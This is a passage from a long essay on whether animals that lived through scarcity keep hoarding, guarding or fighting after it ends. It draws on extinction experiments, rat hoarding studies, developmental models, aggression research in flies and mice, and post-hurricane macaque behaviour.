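The simple value-update rule predicts the opposite, that an agent rewarded less often should switch to any given alternative sooner once rewards stop. An agent that succeeded on one try in ten has learned a value of about 0.1, and one that succeeded on nine in ten has learned about 0.9. Each failure reduces either value by the same fraction, so the agent that was rewarded less often always has the lower value.

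The effect makes more sense if the animal is trying to work out whether conditions have changed. Suppose each try used to pay with probability p, independently of the others. Under the old conditions, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An animal rewarded on one try in ten has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row while rewards continue at that rate, so it isn't being stubborn if it keeps trying after such a run. For an animal rewarded on nine tries in ten, the chance of just two failures in a row is 1% (0.1²). The first animal would have to fail 44 times in a row to have a run that unlikely.

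The probability that the old conditions still hold depends on both these figures and how common such changes are. Suppose an animal reasons correctly from what it has seen, starts out 99% confident that nothing has changed, and never gets a reward after a change. If nine in ten tries were rewarded under the old conditions, two failures bring it to about even odds. If only one in ten were rewarded, it is still 92% confident after 20 failures and reaches even odds only after 44.

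One explanation of the partial reinforcement extinction effect is that animals respond to the number of expected rewards that have failed to arrive. Twenty failures amount to two missing rewards if the old chance of reward was one in ten, and two failures amount to 1.8 if it was nine in ten. These counts are nearly equal, although the second run of failures is much stronger evidence of a change. When the old chance of reward was low, counting missing rewards and weighing the evidence give similar results, and the number of failures needed before the behavior stops is roughly inversely proportional to that chance. Gallistel (2012) calls this relation an experimentally established fact about the effect and asks whether the best possible detector of change would behave in the same way.

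Predators in the wild also fail often. Anselme and Güntürkün cite success rates of 14–38% for hunting leopards and 47% for peregrine falcons. If hunts are independent, a leopard with a 14% success rate has a 22% chance of failing ten times in a row even when prey has not become scarcer, compared with about 0.2% for a falcon. If a leopard gave up after as few failures as a falcon reasonably could, it would abandon good hunting grounds.

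Although slow extinction can reflect sound inference, animals may instead persist because they have learned to tolerate failure, which would be closer to a disposition. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, attribute the effect to experience of unrewarded trials rather than to a low overall rate of reward. Their result counts against the idea that animals just notice a change sooner when rewards used to come quickly, but it is compatible with both inference from individual failures and a learned tolerance of them. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) is harder to reconcile with a permanent tolerance of failure, because if the extra persistence shrinks during a delay between training and extinction, at least part of it depends on a memory that fades.

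Scarce rewards make behavior more persistent in some respects but not others. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), partial reward made subjects more likely to keep choosing an option during extinction, but it had reduced their choice of that option during training by much more. Trask and colleagues note that animals fed before a session tend to keep up a richly rewarded response better than a poorly rewarded one. A history of scarce reward may therefore prolong a behavior after the rewards stop without helping it persist when the animal is already fed.

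How a reward or danger ends may affect whether the learned behavior returns. According to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, gradually reducing the number of shocks, instead of stopping them at once, kept a learned fear from returning in rats. An abrupt end may lead the animal to treat safety as a new situation and keep the old memory intact, while a gradual end may lead it to revise that memory. By the same reasoning, behavior learned under unreliable rewards should fade slowly but be less likely to return, because the animal treats training and extinction as one situation. Slow extinction and relapse would then have different causes, and a hard life could slow extinction while making relapse less likely.

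### When the behavior hides the change

In all these experiments, the animal performs the behavior and finds that it no longer brings a reward. Avoidance is different, because an animal that keeps avoiding a shock doesn't find out that the shock has been turned off. In *Traumatic Avoidance Learning* (1953), Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs in a box with two compartments. A severe shock came several seconds after a signal unless the dog had jumped over a barrier into the other compartment. The dogs soon jumped in time on nearly every trial. When the experimenters turned off the shock, the dogs went on jumping for as many as 200 trials, often faster than before.

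The formula for a run of failures shows why 200 trials made so little difference. A dog that jumps in time receives no shock whether or not the apparatus is still dangerous, so no number of safe landings can reveal whether the danger is gone. A rat pressing a lever that no longer works, by contrast, gains a little evidence of the change with every press.

Solomon and his colleagues also blocked the jump with a sheet of glass, so that the dog had to stay where it was and discover that no shock came. Some of the dogs then stopped jumping, but others jumped again when they could. Ignorance alone cannot explain their behavior, which seems to fit the dispositional reading better than a rat's slowness to stop pressing a lever. But the glass also changed the surroundings, so the dogs may have learned that the compartment was safe with the glass in place, just as Bouton's rats learned that the lever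 was useless in a particular box.

Exposure therapy for phobias and other forms of anxiety follows a similar procedure. The patient faces the feared object without the option of leaving, and the fear declines when nothing bad happens. Anselme and Güntürkün report that about 19–62% of patients who benefit at first later relapse, many of them in surroundings different from where they had the therapy. Discovering that a danger has gone can therefore be necessary for change but not enough to make it last.

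### How far this carries over to hoarding and guarding

None of these animals was storing food or defending it against a rival, so the experiments apply to hoarding and guarding only by analogy. The analogy differs for each behavior because an animal gets different information from hoarding than from guarding.

A hoarder can see when food is plentiful again, unlike a dog that keeps jumping to avoid shocks and so never finds out that they have stopped. But the hoarder cannot easily tell whether shortages have ended for good. If famine used to come in one year out of ten, there would be a 35% chance of ten good years in a row even if nothing had changed, and it would take 44 good years to bring that chance down to 1%. Few animals live that long, and a person who hoards through decades of plenty may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from a dangerous past. This argument is weaker if the hoarder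 ignores other evidence that shortages have become less likely, such as a new irrigation system or a reliable grain reserve.

Guarding is closer to avoidance, because an animal that never leaves its food unattended cannot find out whether its neighbors would still take it. If rivals have enough to eat, they may stop approaching, which gives the guard some evidence that the dogs lacked, although rivals may also stay away because they have learned to. Guarding also takes time and risks injury, so a guard has more reason to try stopping than a dog that only has to jump a low barrier.

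If an animal stops guarding, experiments on renewal and resurgence suggest that it could start again when food runs short or a peaceful alternative fails. Only a comparison with an animal that had never needed to guard could show that resuming the behavior reflected a conditional disposition. Epstein's pigeon provided a similar comparison between two keys, and its old preference returned while neither key produced a reward. We would have similar evidence if an animal resumed guarding where it was useless and an inexperienced neighbor did not guard. If the first animal then stopped after a few unrewarded attempts, it would have kept a readiness to try guarding again rather than a need to guard whatever the result.

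## Early food deprivation and hoarding in adult animals

Hoarding experiments on rats provide the comparison needed to test whether early scarcity leaves a tendency that appears only under certain conditions. From the early 1940s, psychologists gave some young rats scant or irregular meals, let them eat freely for months, and then tested them as adults alongside rats that had always had enough food.

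In most of these experiments, a door in the rat's cage opens onto an alley with food pellets at the far end, and the experimenter counts the pellets the rat carries back to its cage, usually over half an hour. Guerra (1973), in *The effect of preweaning infantile food deprivation on hoarding in adult rats*, defines hoarding as carrying food or objects into the home cage from outside. Experimenters often feed the rats just before the trial because, as Stamm explains in *Hoarding*, a hungry rat stops to eat the first pellets it brings back.

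### Irregular meals after weaning

J. McVicker Hunt described the best-known of these experiments in *The Effects of Infant Feeding-Frustration upon Adult Hoarding in the Albino Rat* (1941). He split litters, underfeeding some rats and giving their littermates unlimited food. Some of the underfed rats began 15 days of irregular, inadequate meals at 24 days old, soon after weaning, and others at 32 days. All the rats then had unlimited food for about five months.

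In the first adult tests, while food was still unlimited, the rats that had gone hungry in infancy hoarded no more than their littermates. Hunt then put all the rats on short rations for several days. The rats that had gone hungry starting at 24 days of age now hoarded more than two and a half times as many pellets as their littermates, while those deprived starting at 32 days did not differ reliably from theirs.

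Unlike Allport's miser, the younger rats stood out only when food ran short again, so their result looks like a conditional disposition. But the effect was reliable only in the group that started at 24 days, not in the group that started just eight days later, at 32 days. The two results may differ by chance, so they do not establish that the younger rats were more sensitive.

Attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. In 1947, Hunt, Harold Schlosberg, Eliot Stellar and Richard Solomon again found more hoarding in rats that had experienced feeding frustration in infancy. *Evaluating an Animal Model of Compulsive Hoarding in Humans* (Andrews-McClymont, Lilienfeld and Duke, 2013) cites two further experiments from 1951, one that found an increase and one that found none. *Effects of Early Experience Upon The Behavior of Animals* (Beach and Jaynes, 1954), a review of the wider field,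 called much of the evidence "equivocal and of undetermined reliability". The early samples were small, and rats vary a great deal in how much they hoard, so a few heavy hoarders can move a group's average.

*The Effects of Infantile Experiences Upon Adult Behavior in Animal Subjects* (1954) describes a larger experiment, which varied competition for milk by raising 120 newborn rats in litters of 6 or 12. As adults, rats from the large litters hoarded significantly more food and won more contests over it. They also bit and struggled more when people handled them. Another 84 rats that lived in groups of 6 or 12 only as adults showed no lasting differences, which suggests the timing of the crowding mattered.

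Littermates in that experiment were not independent cases, because they shared a mother. If half of the 120 rats grew up in litters of 12, those 60 came from only five litters. Mothers also behaved more maternally toward small litters, and rats from large litters were more anxious in new situations. An anxious rat might bring home more pellets because the alley frightens it, regardless of what it has learned about food. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues describe evidence that rats carry food to wherever they feel safest, and Bentley (1967), in *The Effects of Subcortical Brain Damage on Hoarding*, cites a finding that rats hoard more when the alley is an open plank.

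### Hoarding after a shortage in adulthood

A few days of restricted feeding will usually make adult rats hoard, even if they were not deprived of food in infancy. Hoarding declines once food is unlimited, but according to Stamm, it often stays high for several days before dropping sharply. If the experimenter restricts food again, the rats immediately resume hoarding, and each tends to repeat its original pattern, with the heavy hoarders again hoarding the most.

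This quick return may reflect familiarity with the apparatus rather than a lasting effect of hunger. Even under good conditions, a rat takes several days to begin hoarding the first time, but it spends much of that delay exploring the alley or trying to escape from it. Rats moved to a strange cage carried home about a tenth as many pellets as before, and even a fresh batch of pellets cut hoarding to a third for a day. To show that past hunger had a lasting effect, an experimenter would need to compare an experienced rat with one that knew the alley equally well but had never gone short of food.

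How long rats keep hoarding when food is plentiful also depends on their strain. Stamm compared an inbred black hooded strain, which hoarded a median of 47 pellets per trial, with an Irish strain, which hoarded a median of 7. When each cage always contained a pile of pellets, the Irish rats had virtually stopped hoarding by the fifth day, while the hooded rats were still hoarding some pellets after 16 days.

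Part of this gap arises because the hooded rats hoarded more at the start. The Irish rats went from 7 pellets to 1 in five days. If hoarding had fallen by the same fraction each day in both strains, the hooded rats would have needed about ten days to go from 47 to 1. They were still hoarding after that, so their hoarding probably also faded more slowly. The difference is inherited, as are the tendencies that selection under food shortage can produce. Two animals can therefore go through the same shortage and recovery and still differ in how long they keep hoarding.

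For the most part, adult hoarding follows the animal's present need. In *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight*, rats foraged for two hours a day at −15 °C, with food 1, 4 or 16 meters from a warm shelter. The experimenters gradually lowered the rats' weight by spacing out the sessions, then let them regain it. The rats ate the same amount in each session however much weight they had lost, but the amount they hoarded rose in a straight line with the loss. In simplified form,

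food hoarded = k × (normal weight − present weight)

where k is the amount of food the rat stores for each gram of weight it has lost. A rat at its normal weight has no deficit, so the formula predicts no hoarding. This is roughly what the instrumental reading leads one to expect, since stored food is worth more to an animal that is running down its reserves.

*Diet self selection and food hoarding after food deprivation by Siberian hamsters* similarly reports that adult females hoarded more after fasts of 32 and 56 hours, with the largest increase on the first day of refeeding. An animal without food has nothing to store, so hoarding caused by a shortage may become visible only after the shortage ends. On that first day, the hamsters were hoarding despite having plenty of food, but their bodies had not yet made up the loss.

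The hamsters went through both fasts, and the second began only after their weight, eating and hoarding had recovered. They lost more weight and kept up their larger hoards for more days when the long fast came first than when it came second. The opposite should have happened if the first fast had made them more sensitive to hunger, so in these adults one bout of hunger did not visibly strengthen the response to the next.

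Rats can also adjust what they store to a particular deficiency. Bentley describes a 1954 experiment by Gross and Cohn in which 12 rats ate a diet without vitamin B for 35 to 46 days. By the end, they hoarded more normal pellets relative to pellets without the vitamin than they had before. After more than six weeks back on a normal diet, all 12 hoarded fewer normal pellets than at the end of the deprivation. In 1955, Gross, Fisher and Cohn found the same kind of reversal with a diet that causes rickets. Rats formed a preference for normal pellets after about 40 days on that diet but not after 29, and they kept it when the experimenters moved the pellets or mixed the two kinds in one bin.

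These experiments show that a lasting shortage can change what an adult rat stores, and that the change weakens when the shortage ends. It is less clear whether the change disappears, because the experiments compared the rats' later food preference with their preference at the end of the deprivation, when it was strongest. The experiments do not show that vitamin deficiency makes rats hoard more overall, because the rats were choosing between two foods.

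### Smaller, leaner bodies

Hunt's result could also be explained without the rats having learned anything from their early hunger. A rat underfed while growing may become a smaller, leaner adult, so a given period without food leaves it in greater need.

Smart and Dobbing (1977) argued in *Increased thirst and hunger in adult rats undernourished as infants* that rats underfed early in life are thirstier and hungrier as adults. They gave nursing mothers about half the usual amount of food and kept the young on small rations until they were 42 days old. After that the rats could eat as much as they liked, but at 16 weeks they still weighed 32% less than well-fed rats. In tests after 23 hours without water, they pressed a lever for water at a higher rate than the well-fed rats did, and in an unfamiliar cage they drank more often during the first five minutes.

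The thirst is the most telling part of the result because these rats had always had unlimited water when they were young, so they could not have learned it from a water shortage. In a second experiment, with rats whose mothers had also been on half rations during pregnancy, Smart and Dobbing measured how much the adults ate and drank when both food and water were unlimited. The previously underfed males ate less than the others, 22.0 grams a day against 26.2. But relative to body weight raised to the power 0.75, a standard adjustment for small animals burning more energy per gram, they ate 13% more and drank 19% more. Smart and Dobbing attributed this to their leaner bodies, which contain a larger share of tissue that uses energy, and suggested that the extra thirst might partly follow from eating more dry food.

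They did not test hoarding, but their argument applies to it through the formula above. Suppose two rats have the same k, and after a day without food the well-fed one has lost 20 grams and the formerly underfed one has lost 30. The second rat will store 50% more food, though both follow the same rule. Neither hoards before the fast, because neither has a deficit yet. Hunt found this pattern, in which a difference appears only under renewed shortage, and it does not require the rats to remember the first shortage.

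To separate a larger k from a larger deficit, an experimenter would have to make the two rats equally hungry, which is difficult. If both go without food for the same number of hours, the lean rat is probably worse off. If both are held at 80% of their normal weight, the lean rat may still suffer more because it had less fat to lose. A fixed daily ration could have the opposite effect, since the lean rat is smaller and needs less food. Smart and Dobbing thought the best method in theory was to feed each rat the same proportion of what it normally eats.

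The litter-size experiment does not fit their explanation well. Males from large litters weighed less than males from small ones well into adulthood, but rats from large litters hoarded more even though they tended to eat less and to approach food more slowly when hungry. Hungrier rats should approach food faster, so something besides appetite probably contributed, perhaps the timidity already mentioned.

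Underfeeding a mother may also change how she treats her young. Smart, Stephens and Katz (1983), in *Growth and development of rats artificially reared*, dealt with this by taking pups from their mothers and feeding them a milk substitute. One group received enough to gain weight normally and another received less, while a third stayed with their mothers for comparison with normal development. The rats then had unlimited food for three months before the adult behavior tests. A difference between the two artificially fed groups therefore cannot come from the mother.

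### Starlings and pups without a proper nest

Clare Andrews and colleagues studied early competition for food without severely underfeeding chicks in *Early life adversity increases foraging and information gathering in European starlings* (2015). They moved wild chicks between nests when the birds were 2 to 12 days old, so that one sibling became the largest in its brood and another became the smallest and had to compete harder at each feeding. When the birds were at least ten months old, the researchers compared how they ate and searched for food.

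The disadvantaged birds ate more than their siblings only after a period without food, which again fits the conditional pattern. But the early disadvantage apparently had two other effects that did not depend on renewed hunger. The disadvantaged birds were fatter, and they spent more time digging for food hidden in sand even when the same food lay freely available beside them. Digging lets a bird learn where else to find food, which could be useful if the free supply stopped.

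These birds are also weak evidence that early competition causes damage. Unlike Smart and Dobbing's lean rats, they carried more fat than their siblings, and they foraged more efficiently. Unlike them, their siblings found less food when they spent more time digging. Early competition may still have harmed the disadvantaged birds in ways that a foraging test does not detect.

Recent work on rats often uses the scarcity-adversity model, which Perry, Finegood and colleagues present in *Developing a neurobehavioral animal model of poverty* (2019). The scarce resource is nesting material. A mother without enough of it cannot build a proper nest, and she handles her pups more roughly. The experimenters do not restrict the pups' food directly, so later effects may come from altered maternal care. Doherty, Blaze and colleagues found that the effects also vary with sex and age in *Phenotypic outcomes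 in adolescence and adulthood in the scarcity-adversity model of low nesting resources outside the home cage* (2017). The model is useful for studying how a deprived mother affects her young, but it provides little evidence about whether a hungry pup becomes an adult that hoards.

### When an early lesson should last

If early hunger can leave a lasting tendency, it is unclear why evolution allows it, since food may be plentiful by the time the animal grows up. Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan have studied this with mathematical models of sensitive periods, the stages of life when experience shapes an animal most. In *The Evolution of Sensitive Periods in a Model of Incremental Development* (2016), a simulated animal is born into one of two environments, here called lean and rich, and stays there for life. In each period of its youth, it receives a sign of which environment it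 is in. It gives up nothing to get the sign, but the sign is sometimes wrong. The animal then either waits or takes an irreversible step toward a body and behavior suited to one environment. The model finds the best choice at every point by working backward from adulthood.

If each sign is right 80% of the time and both environments are equally common, each lean sign multiplies the odds of a lean environment by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After three lean signs the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. A rich sign in the next period lowers it only to 94%, so an animal whose first few experiences agreed should stop responding to new ones and continue to prepare for lean conditions. In the model, individuals with more consistent early signs lost their flexibility sooner, and sensitive periods rarely resulted from age alone. Some simulated animals kept developing for one environment after the evidence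 had begun to favor the other. An animal that is almost fully developed for one set of conditions may do better to finish than to end up suited to neither.

The calculation changes if the environment can change. Let p be the animal's confidence that conditions are lean, and s the probability that they switch in any one period. After n periods without further information, its confidence should be

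½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2s)ⁿ

If conditions have a 1% chance of switching between scarcity and plenty each period, an animal that was 98% confident food was scarce should still be about 90% confident ten periods later. If the chance is 10%, its confidence should fall to about 55%, barely better than a guess. Early hunger is therefore a useful guide to later conditions when shortages last for much of a lifetime, but of little use when they come and go within a season. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan simulated development under changing conditions in *Sensitive Periods, but Not Critical Periods, Evolve in a Fluctuating Environment* (2022). Sensitive periods still evolved, at various ages, but the simulated animals always kept some ability to adjust late in development.

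These models apply only loosely to Hunt's rats. The simulated animals develop a trait, whereas the rats seem to have kept a readiness to respond to a later shortage. This readiness would put an animal at little disadvantage while food is plentiful, so one might expect it to evolve even where early hunger predicts adult conditions rather poorly.

If early hunger prepares an animal for shortage, animals that went hungry in infancy should cope with later shortage better than animals that were always well fed. If early hunger only harms them, they should do worse, or at least no better, in both shortage and plenty. The large-litter rats' success in contests over food and the starlings' efficient foraging both favor preparation, but neither shows that the animals would survive a famine better or leave more young. The permanent stunting of Smart and Dobbing's rats looks much more like harm.

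In *The Evolution of Predictive Adaptive Responses in Human Life History* (2013), Nettle, Frankenhuis and Rickard considered the possibility that early adversity predicts the future state of an animal's own body rather than its future environment. A rat that grows up lean has smaller reserves, so storing food at the first sign of shortage makes sense for it even if the shortage is no worse than the one its neighbors face. Its hoarding would then be instrumental, since it meets a current need, and the lasting effect of the early hunger would be the lean body. If the rat still hoarded more than a well-fed littermate after the two had been matched for weight and fat, that explanation would fail, and the case for a conditional disposition to hoard when food is short would be much stronger.

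## Aggression after competition in flies, mice and monkeys

Unlike hoarding, fighting requires a rival, so what an animal gains by attacking depends on how the rival responds. A shortage may make an animal more aggressive because the resource is now worth more to it. The animal may also learn about its rivals or its own strength from the fights that follow. The effect of the resource's higher value should end once the animal has eaten, but the effect of learning could last much longer.

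### Hungry flies and crowded flies

Edmunds, Wigby and Perry (2021), in *‘Hangry’ Drosophila*, tested 265 pairs of male fruit flies. Some pairs had food until shortly before the test, while others had gone 24, 48 or 72 hours without it. A further 24 pairs had not eaten since they emerged as adults five or six days earlier. Each pair then met in a vial with a single patch of food two millimeters wide. Aggression tended to rise with the length of the fast and was reliably higher than in fed flies from 48 hours on. The hungry males fought more even though they had lost weight, which ought to have made them weaker fighters.

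Hungry males also spent more time on the food patch, and pairs that spent more time there fought more. They may have fought because food was worth more to them, or because they kept running into each other on a tiny patch. Food also attracts females, so a male with poor prospects of survival may have been fighting for a last chance to mate. In all three explanations, the flies are responding to current conditions. They were still hungry during the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have fought less after a meal.

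Hunger can also reduce fighting. *Aggressive Behaviour of Drosophila suzukii in Relation to Environmental and Social Factors* reports that males of this related species became more aggressive after two hours without food but less aggressive after twelve. The twelve-hour flies also moved less, perhaps because they were kept in empty tubes and became dehydrated, whereas Edmunds and colleagues gave their flies moist agar. An animal may therefore stop fighting during a long shortage because it is too weak, even though it wants the food as much as before.

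The same three researchers also tested flies after a shortage had ended, in *A resource-poor developmental diet reduces adult aggression in male Drosophila melanogaster* (2021). They raised larvae on food with little, moderate or plentiful yeast, the larvae's main source of protein, and then gave all the adults standard food until two hours before the test. Males raised on the richest diet were more likely to lunge at an opponent than those raised on either of the poorer diets, but the total time spent on aggression did not differ. Poorly fed larvae became lighter adults, but weight did not explain the difference in lunging.

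Early food shortage thus had, if anything, the opposite effect to adult hunger. Edmunds (2020), in *The Function and Evolutionary Ecology of Intra-Sexual Aggression in Drosophila melanogaster*, suggests that hunger makes food more valuable to an adult, whereas a poor diet during growth leaves it less able to fight. A larva has no legs or wings, so it could not have learned to lunge during the shortage, and the lasting effect must have come through its development.

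*Carry-over effects of resource competition and social environment on aggression* (Kilgour, Norris and McAdam, 2019) studied the effects of past competition, rather than past hunger, in two inbred strains of fruit fly, one much more aggressive than the other. The flies spent four days in groups of 30 or 300. Each group had the same amount of food, which was ample for the small groups and too little for the large ones (Julia Kilgour, *Why so aggressive?*, TheScienceBreaker). Some groups contained a single strain, and others mixed the two in different proportions. Before and after the four days, the researchers put individual flies with an unfamiliar fly and one patch of food, and counted aggressive acts.

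Competition for food had no consistent effect on the flies' aggression. Males from single-strain groups became more aggressive whether they had been crowded or not, so food shortage cannot explain the change. Being four days older may have contributed. In crowded mixed groups, males became less aggressive when the two strains were equal in number, but when one strain made up a quarter of the flies, males of that strain became more aggressive, whichever strain it was. Females' aggression did not change in any group.

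Only some of the crowded males became more aggressive, whereas all of them should have if shortage left a general tendency to fight. The results don't fit a simple effect of winning either. Aggression rose both in males of the aggressive strain when most of their rivals were mild and in males of the mild strain when most of their rivals were aggressive, although the first group presumably won more often and the second presumably lost more often. Kilgour and colleagues did not record fights during the four days, so these wins and losses are a guess. Crowding also changed two things at once, because a fly among 300 has less food and meets more flies.

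The males' experience still affected them in a new setting with a stranger, but such effects can be brief in flies. Flies reared with other flies fight less, but a single day alone reverses this, according to *Pleiotropic Effects of DDT Resistance on Male Size and Behaviour*.

### The winner effect

In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to attack again, which is known as the winner effect. Rillich and Stevenson (2011), in *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, staged knockout tournaments between male crickets. When winners met other winners five minutes later, their fights were fiercer and longer than those of the previous round. After a 20-minute gap, they were not. Crickets that were unusually aggressive from the start would still have been aggressive after 20 minutes, so the tournament had not simply selected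 them.

Dayu Lin and colleagues at New York University found a much more durable effect in male mice. NYU's *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression* describes how, for ten minutes at a time, the researchers put a non-aggressive male into the home cage of a male that lived alone. According to The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies*, some residents won on one day, others on five days in a row and others on ten. Those with the most wins attacked sooner and for longer. The ten-day winners attacked strangers even faster than familiar opponents and, unlike the mice with fewer wins, remained combative after a week alone. Lin concluded that aggression "becomes a trait of the animal".

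The researchers traced the change to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a brain area that drives attack. Nerve cells there receive many of their signals through tiny outgrowths called dendritic spines. After one or five days of winning, mice had more spines on these cells than mice that had never fought. After five days, the connections from another brain area, the posterior amygdala, had also grown stronger, and the cells received more spontaneous signals.

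By the tenth day, the number of spines and the spontaneous signaling had returned to the level of inexperienced mice. But the cells kept more mushroom spines, a broad type with room for more receptors. These spines may hold a connection at its new strength for longer. The early changes appear to cause the later ones. When the researchers used light to activate the hypothalamus and the amygdala together, imitating a victory, the connection strengthened and the mice became more aggressive. When they silenced the circuit, winning no longer produced the mushroom spines.

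A lasting change in the brain is not by itself evidence for the dispositional reading, because a rat's knowledge that a lever delivers pellets must also have some physical basis. The week of isolation does not establish that reading either, because a mouse with no opponents can't discover that attacking has stopped working. Similarly, the learned value of grabbing stays at 1 in an agent that never grabs. The ten-day winners remembered their experience for a week, but the experiment had not removed the advantage of attacking.

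Lin suggests that a single win may be luck, while a long run of wins is good evidence that a mouse fights well. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to be a strong fighter, which wins 90% of its fights, or an average one, which wins half. Each win multiplies the odds that it is strong by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The probability that it is strong is 64% after one win, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. Each defeat multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so two defeats would make a five-day winner doubt its strength, while a ten-day winner would need four.

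A mouse that learned in this way would stay aggressive after a week alone because it still reasonably expected to win. That expectation would be wrong only because the experimenters had chosen docile opponents. The case for an aggressive disposition would be much stronger if mice that had won for ten days kept attacking after a long series of defeats.

Another experiment from Lin's laboratory tested the role of dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward. The researchers prevented cells in one part of the brain from releasing it into the lateral septum, a region that regulates aggression. According to NYU Langone's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs*, inexperienced males then never learned to fight, but experienced fighters continued to fight. This is consistent with fighting having become independent of the reward that taught it, but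 the experienced males may still have been fighting for what they gain by driving off an intruder, which blocking the signal did not remove.

### Mice that work for the chance to attack

Some male mice find attacking another mouse rewarding enough to work for it. Golden (2017) studied this with methods from addiction research, in which animals press a lever for a drug, but made the reward an opportunity to attack. About 19% of the mice pressed intensely and kept going as the number of presses required went up. These mice were also more prone to relapse and less deterred by punishment. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* also reports that such mice choose a fight over food.

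The figure of 19% probably overstates how common this is. Researchers in this field often first exclude the 20–30% of males that do not attack. If Golden did so, the group would be about 13–15% of all males of the strain. The opponents in such studies are also usually younger and smaller than the mouse that presses the lever, so a fight is less risky than one against an equal.

Male CD1 mice also press a lever for peaceful contact, through a mesh, with a mouse of their own age and size, so pressing to reach another mouse does not prove a wish to fight. *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* (Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared attacks that mice had pressed a lever for with attacks on intruders that arrived without a press. A mouse that presses first is seeking the encounter, whereas an attack without a press can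 be just a reaction to the intruder.

For a minority of mice, aggression seems to be rewarding in itself. They get neither food nor territory for pressing the lever, and they give up food to do it. Their resistance to punishment doesn't prove that they have stopped weighing consequences, since a mouse may accept a punishment because it values the attack more.

Evidence that behavior learned under scarcity becomes a lasting disposition would have to come from animals that first fought for food and then came to value fighting for itself. The nearest evidence comes from work by N. N. Kudryavtseva and colleagues, whose male mice won daily fights for 20 days and then had two weeks without any. *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens*, which summarizes this work, reports that the mice were more aggressive after the break than before it. However, these mice had not learned to fight over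 scarce food.

An appetite can grow when an animal cannot satisfy it, whereas a memory of past success would not become stronger without use. The winners also became impulsive and hyperactive and repeated pointless movements, which doesn't look like the efficient pursuit of an advantage. Alternatively, the break itself may have made them more aggressive, as isolation does to flies, if they spent it alone. Testing this would require putting mice that had never won a fight through the same two weeks.

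### Macaques after Hurricane Maria

Scarcity does not necessarily produce aggression. About 1,800 rhesus macaques live without predators on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico. Pavez-Fox, Siracusa and colleagues (2025) note in *Socioecological drivers of injuries and aggression in female and male rhesus macaques* that the animals always have food and water. On 20 September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63% of the island's vegetation. Food was still available, but shade became scarce. Exposed ground on the island often exceeds 40°C, and shaded ground is about 7°C cooler.

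Rhesus macaques are among the most despotic primates, and researchers expected them to become more aggressive and less tolerant of each other after the storm. In the first year, they instead found the monkeys more tolerant. Testard, Shergold and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties*, then examined whether the change had lasted. They compared observations of 790 adults in seven social groups from 2013–2017 and 2018–2022, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic. They counted monkeys within two meters of each other as tolerating one another, and recorded aggression separately.

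In 2018, the monkeys' tendency to be near others was 1.72 standard deviations above its level before the hurricane (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 1.83), and had more than tripled in raw terms. From two to five years after the storm, it was still between 0.47 and 0.84 standard deviations above the pre-hurricane level. Population growth does not explain the increased closeness, because the number of monkeys on the island had hardly changed. Aggression fell and stayed lower, even though the monkeys were together more often. They did not consistently groom each other more.

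Tolerance also predicted survival after the storm. Of 431 adults that the researchers followed after the storm, 155 died within five years. A monkey with about 13 more partners than another (one standard deviation) had a 42% lower risk of death. Before the storm, the number of partners made no detectable difference. This is a correlation, and healthy monkeys might both live longer and have more partners. But health should have produced the same correlation before the storm, and after it, the number of partners in the hot afternoon predicted survival better than the number in the morning.

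If intolerant monkeys died more often, average tolerance could have risen without any monkey changing its behavior. Such deaths cannot explain the jump in 2018. According to ASU News' *Hurricane changed 'rules of the game' on Monkey Island*, only 2.75% of the macaques died in the immediate aftermath. Even if these had been the least tolerant 2.75%, and tolerance follows a bell curve, their deaths would have raised the average by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Selective deaths could have mattered more over the following five years. If each monkey's tolerance had been fixed, the death rates that Testard and colleagues report would have raised the survivors' average by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, a noticeable part, but less than half, of the later difference.

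The change most likely occurred because fighting was a poor way to get shade. Several monkeys can use the same strip of shade, and a monkey that its neighbors won't tolerate has to sit in the sun. The hungry flies, by contrast, had a patch of food too small to share comfortably. Shortage therefore seems to encourage whatever behavior secures the resource, whether that is fighting or sharing.

The monkeys also became more tolerant when they did not need shade. Contact almost doubled even in the morning, when shade was only about 2°C cooler than open ground, compared with 8°C in the afternoon. In the summer of 2019, the researchers recorded whether 200 monkeys were in shade and whether they were near others. They found that 41% of the times monkeys were close together, they were in exposed areas, so they were not just crowding into the few cool places.

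This spread to other situations fits both readings. The monkeys may have become more tolerant in general. But groups and years with a lot of morning contact also had a lot of afternoon contact, and a monkey may need to stay on good terms with its neighbors all day to get a place beside them when it is hot. If so, sitting with them on open ground in the morning would still help it get shade in the afternoon.

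The study could not show whether tolerance outlasts the shortage of shade, because the shortage had not ended. Satellite images showed the island becoming steadily greener until 2022, but the new growth was mostly grass, which gives monkeys no shade. Tree cover was still far below its old level, and a census in April 2023 found only 167 trees on the upper part of the island's main section.

If enough trees grow back, on the instrumental reading the monkeys should return to their old level of aggression once they learn that they no longer need their neighbors' tolerance to find shade. Groups whose part of the island recovers first should change first. On the dispositional reading, monkeys that lived through the shortage should stay tolerant even when shade is plentiful, and be more tolerant than monkeys that grew up after it. If the disposition is conditional, the two generations should behave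 alike while shade is plentiful, but the older monkeys should become tolerant sooner after the next destructive storm.

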